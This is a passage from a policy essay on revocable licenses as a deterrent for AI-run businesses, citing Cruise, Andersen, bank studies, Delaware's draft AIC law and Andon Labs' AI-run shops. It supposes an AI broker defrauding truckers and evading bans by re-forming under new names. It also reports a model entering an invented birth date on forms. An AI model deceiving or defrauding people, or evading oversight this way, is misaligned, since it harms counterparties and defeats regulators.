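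Cruise's fines were far smaller, totaling about $2.1 million. The company paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency for incomplete crash reports, $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report, and $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission.

Investors had valued Cruise at $30 billion in 2021, and within months of the suspension the company cut the internal value of its shares by more than half. Even if Cruise had been worth only $10 billion by October 2023, it would have lost at least $5 billion, more than 2,000 times the fines. The suspension did not cause all of that loss. The crash alone would have hurt Cruise, and General Motors blamed the closure on the cost of expanding and on growing competition. But Cruise's main competitor, Waymo, gained customers during the year when Cruise could not carry any.

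Cruise had never made a profit, so this value came entirely from expected future profits. No fine could have taken it away, which supports the argument that revocation can threaten a firm with losing more than it owns today.

The threat of losing its permits did not deter Cruise, however. The company had billions of dollars to lose and very little to gain by leaving out the dragging, which the regulators were almost certain to discover. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting with the DMV. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Staff had been preoccupied with correcting press reports that wrongly blamed Cruise for the first collision. The investigators did not conclude that Cruise set out to deceive anyone. If they were right, nobody at the company weighed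 the value of the permits against the benefit of silence, and the deterrence condition, G ≤ pV, assumes that somebody does.

### Did other operators take notice?

When Cruise withheld information about a crash in 2023, it already had Uber's example to learn from. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 self-driving Ubers because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, where one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018. Arizona's governor then suspended Uber's testing, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

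Cruise's suspension may have made Waymo more careful, but there is no way to tell what Waymo would have done without it. In February 2024, after the suspension, Waymo announced its first recall, of software that had led two of its cars to hit the same towed pickup truck. But it also had good commercial reasons to avoid accidents when the public was nervous about robotaxis, and federal rules already required it to report crashes. There are also too few robotaxi companies to form a large comparison group.

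The threat of suspension had a clearer effect on Tesla. In 2022 the DMV accused the company of misleading customers with names such as "Autopilot" when its cars needed a human driver's attention. Tesla fought the case for more than three years. In December 2025 the DMV ruled against it and threatened a 30-day suspension of its license to sell cars in California. Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state and kept its license.

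By that stage the regulator had already found the violation and named the penalty, so Tesla faced near-certain punishment unless it made a fairly cheap change. The case is good evidence that a license gives a regulator power over a firm it has caught, but little evidence that it deters firms that expect to go unpunished. Tesla had used the name for years while holding the same license.

### Arthur Andersen

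Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 85,000 employees and $9.3 billion in revenue in 2001. It audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed that December after hiding its debts. Andersen staff in Houston had destroyed large numbers of Enron documents as investigators closed in. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The maximum fine was $500,000, but American rules bar a firm with a felony conviction from auditing public companies. Andersen gave up auditing them by the end of August.

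Many of Arthur Andersen's clients had left before the verdict, because a company needs its auditor to be respectable as well as licensed. The indictment in March 2002 did much of the damage, and the loss of its license then ended the firm's auditing business. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but the firm had already collapsed.

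Andersen, like Cruise, had far more to lose than to gain. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, well under 1 percent of Andersen's revenue. Andersen had also had a recent warning in June 2001, when it paid a $7 million penalty over its audits of another client, Waste Management.

The most likely explanation is that the people who took the risk did not bear most of the loss. Enron was a huge client for Andersen's Houston office and for the partner in charge of the account, but well over a thousand partners owned the firm, so that partner would have lost only a small share of its value if it collapsed. Many of Andersen's auditors also moved to competitors, sometimes with their clients, so the penalty destroyed the firm without ending most careers there.

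It is hard to tell whether Andersen's collapse made other auditors more honest, because Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The act created a new regulator to inspect audit firms and set prison terms of up to 20 years for destroying evidence, so any later improvement could be due to the inspections, the prison terms or the memory of Andersen. Misconduct certainly did not end. In 2022 Ernst & Young, one of the four remaining large firms, paid $100 million because staff had cheated on ethics tests they needed to pass to get or keep their accounting licenses, and because the firm had withheld evidence of the cheating from investigators.

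### Financial advisers who come back

Individual cases can show that losing a license stops an offender. An industry with thousands of license holders provides more evidence about whether the fear of losing a license restrains other license holders.

In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Egan, Matvos and Seru followed about 1.2 million people who registered as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. This registration counts as a license under the test used earlier because regulators can refuse or revoke it. About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, such as selling clients unsuitable investments, and they were about five times as likely as the average adviser to engage in new misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but about 44 percent of those who lost their jobs found work at another advisory firm within a year.

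Most of them had kept their licenses, so they could start again with new clients. Revocation would have prevented at least some of the later offenses, so the study is fairly strong evidence for incapacitation. It is much weaker evidence about deterrence, because it cannot show how many advisers stayed honest for fear of losing their licenses, or how many more would have if revocation had been common.

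Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019) come closer to measuring deterrence in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* After the financial crisis, Congress moved mid-sized advisory firms from federal to state supervision. These firms still needed a license and could lose it, but many now answered to a regulator with less money and fewer staff. Compared with firms that stayed under federal supervision, client complaints against them rose by 30 to 40 percent of the usual rate.

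Complaints rose more in states whose regulators had fewer resources, and among firms farther from the regulator's office or with earlier complaints against them. Regulators can also impose fines and other penalties, so the study cannot isolate the effect of fearing revocation. But it suggests that many firms behave worse when they think nobody is watching, even if their licenses are still worth as much.

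## Does the deterrent depend on limiting competition?

A license is worth more when few firms can get one, so keeping competitors out strengthens the threat of revocation. But opponents' main objection to AI licensing since 2023 has been that it would protect the companies already leading the industry from competition.

### The case against protecting incumbents

Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, responded to Altman's Senate testimony the same week with *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*. It argues that the cost of complying with a license discourages new companies, while OpenAI, with billions of dollars behind it, can easily pay. If the rules applied only to companies above a certain size, a promising startup would have a reason to stay small.

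In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023) worries more about power than about cost. The public gets a restricted service such as ChatGPT, while people inside the company can use the full model, retrain it and build its successor with it. Licensing would widen this gap, because a newcomer would need a board's permission to build a model as good as the leaders'. Howard expects people who want power to seek jobs in the departments that decide who gets permission.

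Howard would rather regulate how people use AI, especially in risky settings such as medicine. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Larkfield's permit, which regulates the use of AI to arrange freight, but it would apply to a license for the laboratory that built Larkfield's model.

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government could not enforce licensing for long, because training keeps getting cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They say Falcon, one of the best open language models of 2023, cost less than $1 million to train. They also argue that licensing would leave only a few companies developing frontier models. If thousands of apps relied on one company's model, a security flaw in it would affect them all, and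 employers using the same hiring tool might all reject the same applicant.

Both arguments could be right, even though a rule that nobody can enforce would seem to keep no one out. Law-abiding startups might stay away while less scrupulous developers ignored the rule. That would also weaken the deterrent, because licensed firms would lose business to unlicensed competitors, and a firm that lost its license could join them.

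The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, makes a parallel argument about copyright licenses, which private owners grant. If developers had to buy licenses for their training data, giant companies could afford them but most startups could not. Owners can also refuse to grant a license, as the legal database Westlaw did to a tiny competitor before suing it out of business. EFF also warns that AI requires so much computing that a few large corporations could end up controlling the technology. Its copyright argument applies to government permits only by analogy, but a regulator's fees and paperwork could exclude newcomers in the same way.

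### Would exemptions answer the critics?

Supporters of licensing reply that it need not burden small companies. Altman proposed licensing only efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities," as quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Anderljung and colleagues would license only the highest-risk activities. The conflict-of-interest rules in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework address the worry about regulatory capture.

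A high threshold would exempt most startups, at least at first. But a company trying to catch up with the leaders would need a license just as it became a serious competitor. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a threshold would help for "a few years" at most, because so many developers could eventually afford to build a model of any given ability that a government couldn't police them all. The regulator could keep raising the threshold to exempt small developers, but that would also exempt some dangerous models. Brookings considers licensing especially inadequate if it covers only the largest efforts.

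Conflict-of-interest rules could stop officials from owning shares in the companies they license. The rules would not make compliance cheaper, and officials might still depend on the leading laboratories for technical advice.

### A license that anyone can get

In the earlier examples, Larkfield's permit brought in an extra $10 million a year. Suppose anyone could get a permit by filling in a form, and could rent the same model as Larkfield. New brokers would charge lower commissions until arranging freight paid no better than selling freight software. The permit's extra profit, π, and its franchise value, V, would then both be zero. Revoking the permit would cost Larkfield nothing, as Suarez found for banks under perfect competition.

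Competition can reduce Larkfield's extra profit a great deal before this happens. With a 30 percent chance of revocation, the threat deters Larkfield from keeping the truckers' $925,000 as long as V is at least $3.1 million. That requires an extra profit of only about $343,000 a year, so competition could remove 96 percent of the original $10 million a year and the truckers would still be protected. But if Larkfield could steal ten times as much by booking every load it could find, the permit would have to bring in about $3.4 million a year in extra profit to deter it.

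The barriers that critics object to are therefore one source of the deterrent, and shippers pay for them through higher commissions. But most AI proposals would put the barrier in the wrong place to deter AI-run firms, because they would license laboratories. That would make the laboratories' licenses valuable, not Larkfield's. It might even leave Larkfield with less to lose, because a few protected laboratories could charge it more for its model.

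Evidence from banking supports the link between competition and risk. Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, examined changes in competition that the banks had not caused and found that stronger competition reduced banks' profits and charter values and made the banks substantially riskier. But protecting incumbents may not produce good conduct. In a model by DeNicolo’ and Zotova, banks can enter and leave the industry, and pricing power reduces efficiency. Less competition made those banks riskier in the long run.

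### When competition makes firms more careful

Competition can also make a firm both more careful and more likely to fail. *Does Competition Make Banks More Risk-Seeking?* (Arping, 2014) models a bank that collects deposits, lends them out and decides how closely to monitor its loans. Monitoring takes effort but makes large losses less likely. When savers can easily move their money elsewhere, the bank has to pay them more interest, so its profit margin shrinks.

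A smaller margin brings the bank closer to failure, which gives it a reason to monitor more closely. But a smaller margin also makes the charter less valuable, which gives the bank less reason to protect it. Either effect can be larger, so competition may increase or reduce the care a bank takes.

For example, suppose a bank has no capital and owes its depositors $90 million, and its loans are equally likely to bring in any amount from zero to $300 million. Its chance of failure is 30 percent. Competition then raises what it owes to $99 million, which raises the chance of failure to 33 percent. If the bank responds by monitoring its loans more closely, and this raises the most they can bring in to $310 million, the chance of failure falls to about 32 percent. The bank has become more careful but is still more likely to fail than before.

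*Competition and risk taking in banking* (Arping, 2019), which contains the published version of the model, finds that this always happens, because lower margins do more harm than any extra care can offset. The 2014 paper adds that highly profitable banks build up spare capital to protect their charters, while banks in very competitive markets hold as little capital as they can. A regulator who saw banks making safer loans could therefore wrongly conclude that the banks themselves had become safer.

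Thin margins might similarly lead Larkfield to check its customers' credit more carefully, because a few unpaid bills could ruin it. But thin margins would not necessarily make Larkfield more honest. Being careful helps Arping's bank survive, whereas a broker that is about to fail can stay in business for a while by not paying truckers.

### What the conditions cost

Rules that keep competitors out make a license more valuable, but rules that burden the holder reduce its value. González's *Bank Regulation and Risk-Taking Incentives* studied 251 banks in 36 countries from 1995 to 1999. Banks in countries with stricter rules had less valuable charters. Banks with more valuable charters had fewer bad loans and steadier share prices where the rules were lighter, but the value of the charter made no detectable difference to risk where the rules were strict.

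Strict rules limited risk directly by leaving banks fewer chances to take it. But when the analysis did not adjust for charter value, banks in strict countries were riskier overall, which suggests that the lost incentive mattered more than the direct limits.

This result is harder to interpret because González measured strictness with an index that combines limits on activities such as selling insurance with barriers to opening a bank. The index comes from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Barriers to entry should make existing charters more valuable, so the study cannot show how much each kind of rule contributed. Countries with high scores also tended to have more government control of banking, which could itself lower a bank's value.

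Burdens and competition may reinforce each other. *Bank competition and stability* (Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens, 2011) found that an increase in competition had a larger effect on risk-taking by banks in countries that restricted banks' activities more tightly.

Suppose FMCSA required Larkfield to keep detailed records of its AI's decisions and pay for outside audits, at a cost of $4 million a year. The permit's extra profit would fall to $6 million a year and its franchise value to $54 million. At p = 0.3, the largest gain the threat could deter would fall from $27 million to about $16 million. But audits should catch more cheating. If they raised p to 0.5, the limit would return to $27 million, and if they raised it further, the requirements would strengthen the deterrent. Larkfield's profit would also fall less if every broker had the same costs and could pass some of them on to shippers.

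### Falling AI prices

The price of AI is falling faster than almost any license condition could erode profits. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

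New abilities lose their price advantage fastest. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿, in *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), reports from the same research that after a model sets a record, the cost of matching it at first falls by about 66 percent a quarter, or roughly 75-fold a year. The decline slows after about two years.

These figures describe the cost of a fixed level of performance, not the average price customers pay, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling* (2026) points out. Many customers move to better models instead of paying less for the old ones. How fast the cost falls also depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year.

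A license that covers a single model could therefore lose most of its value within months. If a developer's profit on the model fell 13-fold every year, its future profits would be worth about 7 percent of this year's profit, compared with nine times this year's profit if annual profit held steady. This decline is much steeper than in the earlier case, where Larkfield's profits halved each year. It is probably an overestimate, because the developer's costs fall too and lower prices attract more customers.

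A license for the whole company would hold its value better, because it would also cover the next model. But a developer that had fallen behind would expect little profit from its next model either, so the threat of losing the license would be weakest for the companies most tempted to cut corners to catch up.

Larkfield rents its model, so cheaper AI would raise its profits at first. Cheaper AI would also lower the cost of starting a competing broker. If permits were easy to get, new brokers would soon pass the savings on to shippers, and Larkfield would have no more to lose than before.

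### Other things a firm could lose

A firm can have a lot to lose even in an open market if revocation would destroy something it could not take elsewhere. Larkfield's customer base may be one example, because shippers who have connected their systems to Larkfield's and trained their staff to use them will not leave over a small discount. A new broker could win customers in the same way, but it would have to spend money that it could not recover if it lost its permit, like the money spent on signs and advertising in Klein and Leffler's model.

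AI may weaken this kind of loyalty. Martindale (2026), in *The price of AI is crashing*, suggests that loyalty to an AI vendor has limited appeal when prices fall so quickly. By contrast, 爱范儿 expects models to become more like electricity, with the lasting value in customer relationships, data and the work processes companies build around the models. Both predictions are about companies that sell AI. A broker's ability to keep customers would depend largely on how easily a shipper's own software could switch to a competitor.

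Revocation could also quickly destroy a reputation that took years to build. But customers who hear about fraud may leave whether or not the regulator acts, as many of Arthur Andersen's clients did before the verdict. The license adds to the deterrent only if some customers would otherwise have stayed, including any who would never have heard about the fraud.

Efficiency is another source of value. DeNicolo’ and Zotova found that more efficient banks had higher franchise values. An AI-run firm might struggle to stay more efficient than its competitors, though, because they can rent the same model. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the frontier. And if Larkfield wrote better pricing software, it could sell the software to another broker after losing its permit,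 so only the part of its advantage that it could not sell would add to the deterrent.

The government could instead give every compliant firm a legal privilege, such as the protection from lawsuits that Ball proposes for certified developers. This would not require limiting the number of firms. But if protection saved each broker $2 million a year and anyone could become a broker, competition would force brokers to pass most of the saving on to shippers. A broker that lost its protection could no longer match its competitors' prices and might have to close, but it would lose only what it had spent getting established.

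Deposit insurance is a privilege of this kind. González at first found that banks had more valuable charters in countries with deposit insurance. The association disappeared once the analysis accounted for the possibility that circumstances such as an unstable banking system had led countries to adopt the insurance.

A larger bond is a more dependable substitute. Even if competition had reduced the value of Larkfield's permit to zero, a 30 percent chance of forfeiting a $3.1 million bond would be enough to protect the truckers' $925,000, as long as the bond was the owner's own money. Some startups could not raise $3.1 million, so a bond is also a barrier to entry. But it would not limit the number of brokers, and an honest owner would get the money back on leaving the business.

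## Who would hold the license of an AI-run firm?

A company or a named human would hold the license, because the law grants licenses to people and organizations, and an AI system is neither. Larkfield holds its broker permit as a company, and the one qualified officer the law requires is a human who makes no decisions. If FMCSA revoked the permit, the AI would not lose anything it legally held.

The law assigns blame in the same way. In November 2022 a man in British Columbia asked the AI agent on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it wrongly told him he could book at full price and claim the discount afterward. The airline refused to pay and argued before a tribunal that it was not responsible for the agent's statement. The tribunal called this "remarkable" and ruled against the airline (D'Souza, *Principals*, 2026).

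### A company with nobody in it

The company that holds the license may not need a human owner. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) bases this argument on the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can organize it almost as they like by contract. A person forms an LLC with an operating agreement that requires it to follow a program's decisions, then resigns as its only member. The company can still own property and sign contracts, and the program makes its decisions. Bitcoin helps because software can hold it without a bank account in a human's name.

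Lawyers disagree about whether the company would survive the resignation. State laws commonly dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, and Bayern's argument depends on the operating agreement overriding that rule. Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that existing LLC law does not allow this. Bayern (2019) then asked how an LLC with no members differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. For deterrence, at least, the difference is small. Larkfield's owner reads a monthly summary and never intervenes, so the AI is about as free as it would be with no owner.

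Bayern adds that one permissive state would be enough, because courts elsewhere generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs. That rule helps less with licenses. Other states might have to accept that the company exists, but FMCSA would still decide for itself whether the company was fit to be a broker.

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that software can control a company and expects such companies to do best in crime, where having no human to punish helps most. LoPucki thinks governments would struggle to police them. Software can lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and a company can quickly move to another country's law. Governments, especially in the United States, do not know who controls the companies they charter, so they cannot tell which ones have no human in charge. They also compete to charter companies, so a strict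 government would mostly drive companies elsewhere.

Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) objects that ordinary corporations already behave much as LoPucki fears. This is a fair point about selfishness, but a court can jail an ordinary corporation's executives. A better objection is that human criminals already hide behind shell companies, so the weakness lies in company registers and AI only makes it worse. The United States has done little to fix this weakness, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from a law that would have made them report their owners.

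### Delaware's draft license

Delaware has drafted something close to a license for AI-run firms. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a company managed by an AI agent and owned by a single member. A committee would choose which firms could join a supervised trial. An AIC could not own another AIC, which rules out the simplest chain of AI-run companies with no human owner at the end. Nobody had introduced the draft in the legislature by November 19, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

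Delaware's Secretary of State could immediately end a firm's participation and dissolve its AIC, given "reasonable grounds to believe" that the participant had committed a crime or broken the program's rules, or was about to. The participant could appeal to the committee, which the Secretary chairs, but the draft allows no appeal from the committee's decision. But the clause covers misconduct by the participant, which means the owner. If the AI had cheated customers by itself, officials might have to treat its fraud as the owner's.

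Each firm would also have to finish the trial within 24 months, so it would have little future business to lose as the deadline approached, unless it expected the legislature to make the program permanent. The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, suggests that Delaware's income from chartering companies, more than $2 billion a year, could push the legislature to do that before courts have tested the program.

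John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez make the case for the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). They argue that a legal identity gives injured customers someone to sue, and that without one, AI-run firms will move offshore, out of reach of any court. Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the project, and Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State who would run it.

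### AI-run businesses so far

In the best-known trials, AI systems have made most of the decisions while people or ordinary companies were responsible for them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a version of its model Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses. In the first phase, the shop lost money, partly because employees persuaded the AI to sell them tungsten cubes at a loss. With newer models and better tools, the shop expanded to New York and London and had few loss-making weeks.

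The AI still had to check with a human before buying anything, and it overlooked laws that applied to its deals. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, which a 1958 law forbids, until an employee objected. It also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. If either deal had gone through, the authorities would presumably have pursued Anthropic or Andon Labs.

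In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store run by an AI agent called Luna. Its website calls Luna the "Owner," but Andon's two founders signed the lease, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. In August the store dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). It recommended the dismissal, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). The store was still losing money in September, according to Slashdot's summary of a reporter's visit, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

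Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, where an AI called Mona hires the baristas and orders the supplies. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that running the model often cost at least as much as the café took in that day.

The café's AI has, however, obtained a permit. According to an account quoted in Willison (2026), it applied to the police for outdoor seating through an online service that did not require BankID, the electronic identification that Swedish banks issue to individuals. The police returned the first application, which included the AI's sketch of a street it had never seen, but approved a later one. An AI can therefore do the work of getting a license, at least where nobody checks who is applying.

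In the latest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each ran five online businesses for 77 hours, beginning on November 30, 2026. Each business had $1,000 and a bank account. All 15 lost money, a total of $2,742, and they made 12 sales between them. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the models handled forms written for humans. Google's Gemini 4 Neon twice entered an invented birth date, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Banks open accounts only for people and organizations they can identify, so an identifiable person or organization, presumably Andon Labs, must have held all 15 accounts.

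The threat of revocation would have done little to deter any of the Andon businesses, because a business that loses money and is expected to keep losing it has no franchise value. If models improve enough to run a profitable broker, revocation will take away something valuable, but the same models will also be better at starting a replacement.

### New names are cheap

Larkfield's owner could respond to revocation by forming a new company and running it with the same AI. As calculated earlier, re-entry within three months would lower the largest gain that the threat of revocation deters, from $27 million to about $1 million.

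*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, explains why this problem is hard. In their model, members of a large population repeatedly meet in random pairs. Both do well if they cooperate, but either can gain by cheating the other. Each can see how the other has behaved under its current name, and anyone can take a new name for free.

If people trusted strangers, a cheat could rob one partner after another and change names each time. People can prevent this by treating every newcomer badly until the newcomer has built a good record, so that a cheat who changes names has to start over. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues", and they prove that no other arrangement can produce much more cooperation when people can change names freely and sometimes make mistakes.

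Honest newcomers face the same treatment as returning cheats, because nobody can tell them apart. Suppose Larkfield could reopen under a new name immediately, but truckers insisted on payment in advance from any new broker, which cut a newcomer's profit in half. With a 30 percent chance of revocation, starting over would have to cost Larkfield about $3.1 million to protect the truckers' $925,000. Larkfield would lose $5 million a year in profit, so the truckers would have to insist on advance payment for more than seven months. Every honest new broker would have to get through the same period, and some would decide not to start.

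An entry fee would let people trust newcomers right away, but Friedman and Resnick point out that it would exclude those who expected to earn too little to recover it. They also consider giving each person one free name that they can't replace. A trusted body could use encryption to prevent anyone from getting a second name, without knowing which name belonged to whom. This would treat newcomers fairly, but it requires counting people. Software can copy itself without limit, so a rule of one name per AI would not limit the number of names.

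Trucking regulators already have this problem with companies run by humans. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, identified 1,136 companies applying to start trucking in 2010 that looked like old companies under new names. It found that 18 percent of such applicants were later in severe crashes, compared with 6 percent of other new applicants. The companies most eager to re-enter may therefore be the most dangerous ones.

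FMCSA can shut down a company that is an old one operating under a new identity. It looks for matches in details such as owners, managers, addresses, vehicles and drivers. A broker like Larkfield has no vehicles or drivers, and a new address costs little. Its most valuable asset is what its software has learned about whom to call and what to charge, which the owner can copy in minutes. A human-run broker that reopened would have to rehire its staff, who might reveal the connection. Investigators of Larkfield's successor would need to compare the two firms' software, which FMCSA has never had much reason to do.

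### What should a ban attach to?

Banning only the company Larkfield would leave its owner and the AI free to start again, so a regulator might want to ban the owner or the AI instead.

| Target of the ban | What it would miss | Who else it would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The same owner and AI under a new name | Its employees and regular customers |
| The human owner | A firm in a friend's name, or one with no human member | An owner who did not know about the fraud |
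| The AI agent | A copy with slightly different instructions | Few people, if the ban covers only that agent |
| The underlying model | A firm that switches to another model, and fraud the owner ordered | Every honest firm that uses the model |

Banning the owner works best when the owner chose to cheat. It would be harsh on an investor whose AI cheated without instructions, though it would give investors a reason to find out what their AI was doing. A ban also depends on officials knowing who the owner is. Under Delaware's draft, only companies and other organizations could apply, and they would have to disclose past sanctions against themselves and their "key personnel." A banned owner could form a new company, appoint new personnel and apply again. The draft does not define "key personnel," so it is unclear whether a silent investor would count.

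An AI agent is harder to define than a company. Larkfield's agent consists of a rented model, instructions, a memory of past deals and connections to other software. If the owner rewrites the instructions after a ban and keeps everything else, it is unclear whether the result is the same agent. Delaware's draft would let an owner change an agent's structure, abilities and training without amending the operating agreement, as long as the agreement's summary of them stayed accurate. This flexibility is sensible for routine updates, but a ban would need a much stricter definition of the agent.

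Banning the model would stop every copy, but it would also punish firms that had done nothing wrong. If 5,000 firms used Larkfield's model and 10 of them cheated, a ban would hit the other 4,990 too. Like revoking the laboratory's license, a ban would also be a poor deterrent, because Larkfield's own conduct would hardly affect whether it happened. Officials might still have to halt a faulty model to protect the public.

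Regulators could combine the first three. An order against Larkfield could cover the company, the people who profited from the fraud and any firm that used a substantial part of the same instructions and memory. The July FRONTIER Act would similarly extend a halt to a developer's affiliates and to models derived from the dangerous one. The owner could still evade the order by starting over with new software, but would lose the experience that made re-entry so easy.

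### Registering the agent

A ban on an agent could work only if the people dealing with it could identify it. Under Hadfield's registration scheme, truckers would have to check Larkfield's agent before taking a load, so FMCSA would not have to find and stop the software after a ban. But enforcement would then depend on the truckers. One with an empty truck and a good offer may not check, so the scheme would need penalties for those who don't. Registration would also have to tie each agent to something its owner cannot easily replace, or the owner could register a copy the next day.

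*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues, proposes a more modest system. Each ID would belong to one instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and would let others look up information about it, such as its safety certifications. After an accident, an investigator could use the ID to learn whom to question and whom to ask to shut the system down. The paper argues that IDs are most justified where a system can have large effects, for instance by making payments. Because an ID would not grant permission to operate, withdrawing one would hurt Larkfield only if truckers, banks or websites refused to deal with agents that had none. An ID for a single session would also be too short-lived to build a reputation unless it were linked to a lasting owner or company.

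*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Hadfield and others, 2025) discusses ways to bind an agent to the legal identity of a person or company. This would make re-entry after revocation about as difficult as getting a new legal identity. That is very difficult for a person, but forming a new company can take an afternoon, so the binding would have to extend to the people behind the company.

*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel and colleagues (2026), calls the link from each AI action to a human "thin" identity. The authors think the law also needs "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable goals, because people cannot perfectly control the AI systems they use. They propose an "A-corp," a company that humans own and AI systems run, and that owns the compute its AI systems need. An AI that controlled an A-corp would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the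 same goals, because AIs with different goals could waste its resources. The authors expect each A-corp to become a coherent actor that responds to legal penalties.

If the prediction is right, an A-corp would solve part of the re-entry problem, because a new name would not bring back confiscated compute. The prediction assumes that AI systems have lasting goals and guard resources to pursue them, and nobody has tested it on real companies. It would also require a firm unlike Larkfield, which owns no compute and would lose almost nothing by abandoning its name.

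### Making a human answer for the firm

The law could require every AI-run firm to have a human guarantor, who would be financially liable for the firm's misconduct and might also face a personal ban. A banned human would find it much harder to re-enter the market than an AI would, because a human has only one lifetime and one legal identity. But these penalties would deter the guarantor and might not change the AI's behavior at all, so the guarantor must be able to control the AI.

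Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that Larkfield's AI will keep the truckers' $925,000, and someone with no share in the firm guarantees its debts for $50,000 a year. An outside audit would halve the risk but cost the guarantor $10,000 a year.

If only 30 percent of such frauds led to a successful claim, the guarantor would expect to lose about $14,000 a year. The audit would save about $7,000, so the guarantor would skip it and keep the fee. If the truckers could always claim the money themselves, the expected loss would be about $46,000, the audit would save about $23,000, and the guarantor would pay for it. But a guarantor with only $200,000 could not lose more than that, so the audit would save just $5,000 and the guarantor would skip it. A guarantor therefore has reason to supervise only if victims can collect easily and it has enough to lose.

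An owner who acts as guarantor is a different case, because the owner also profits from the fraud. Repaying $925,000 three times in ten would not deter an owner who kept it the other seven times. The guarantee would have to cost about $3.1 million each time the owner had to pay, as with the bond described earlier.

Under Delaware's draft, the owner would not be liable for an AIC's debts merely because it owned the AIC, but it would be liable if it used the AIC for fraud or knowingly let it work outside its stated purpose. The owner would also have to keep the AIC adequately capitalized, with assets greater than its debts plus a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and creditors could enforce this duty. Read literally, the duty would let unpaid truckers make the owner top up an insolvent Larkfield, which would undo much of the protection, though a court might not read it that way. The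 owner would itself be a company, so the people behind it could still lose no more than they had put in, unless a court held them liable for the company's debts.

Guarantors may also lend their names to firms they never supervise, much as Larkfield's human officer does. A construction company in California can qualify for its license through an individual who has the required experience and must supervise the work. Because some people rented out their qualifications, the state limits how many firms one person can represent and generally requires that person to own a share of each additional firm.

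Even a diligent guarantor who reviews Larkfield's accounts once a month could discover too late that the AI had booked thousands of loads and paid for none of them. Delaware's draft would require the owner to have the technical ability to shut the agent down, but that helps only if something alerts the owner in time. A guarantor could instead set limits in advance, such as a cap on unpaid bills or a rule that the shipper's money goes into an account from which only truckers can draw. The account rule would prevent the AI from taking the $925,000, even if the threat of losing the license did not deter it.

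## Could compute or model access serve as the revocable permit?

An AI-run firm has to stop work if it loses its model or computing power, but it can carry on illegally if it loses only a paper license. Without a model, Larkfield couldn't book a load or answer an email, whereas a human-run broker whose computers failed would still have staff who could work by phone.

Cutting off an AI-run firm's compute or model access would incapacitate the firm as well as punish it. The sooner the firm could replace that access, the less the threat would deter it.

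A sudden shutdown could also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. If Larkfield's AI stopped, nobody would be left to pay its truckers or tell them where to deliver. An order to cut off an AI-run firm would need to put a person in charge of its unfinished business, as a court does when it appoints a trustee for a bankrupt company.

### A chip that stops without a license

The expiring chip license in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* is a small file that the chip itself reads. It would work like this:

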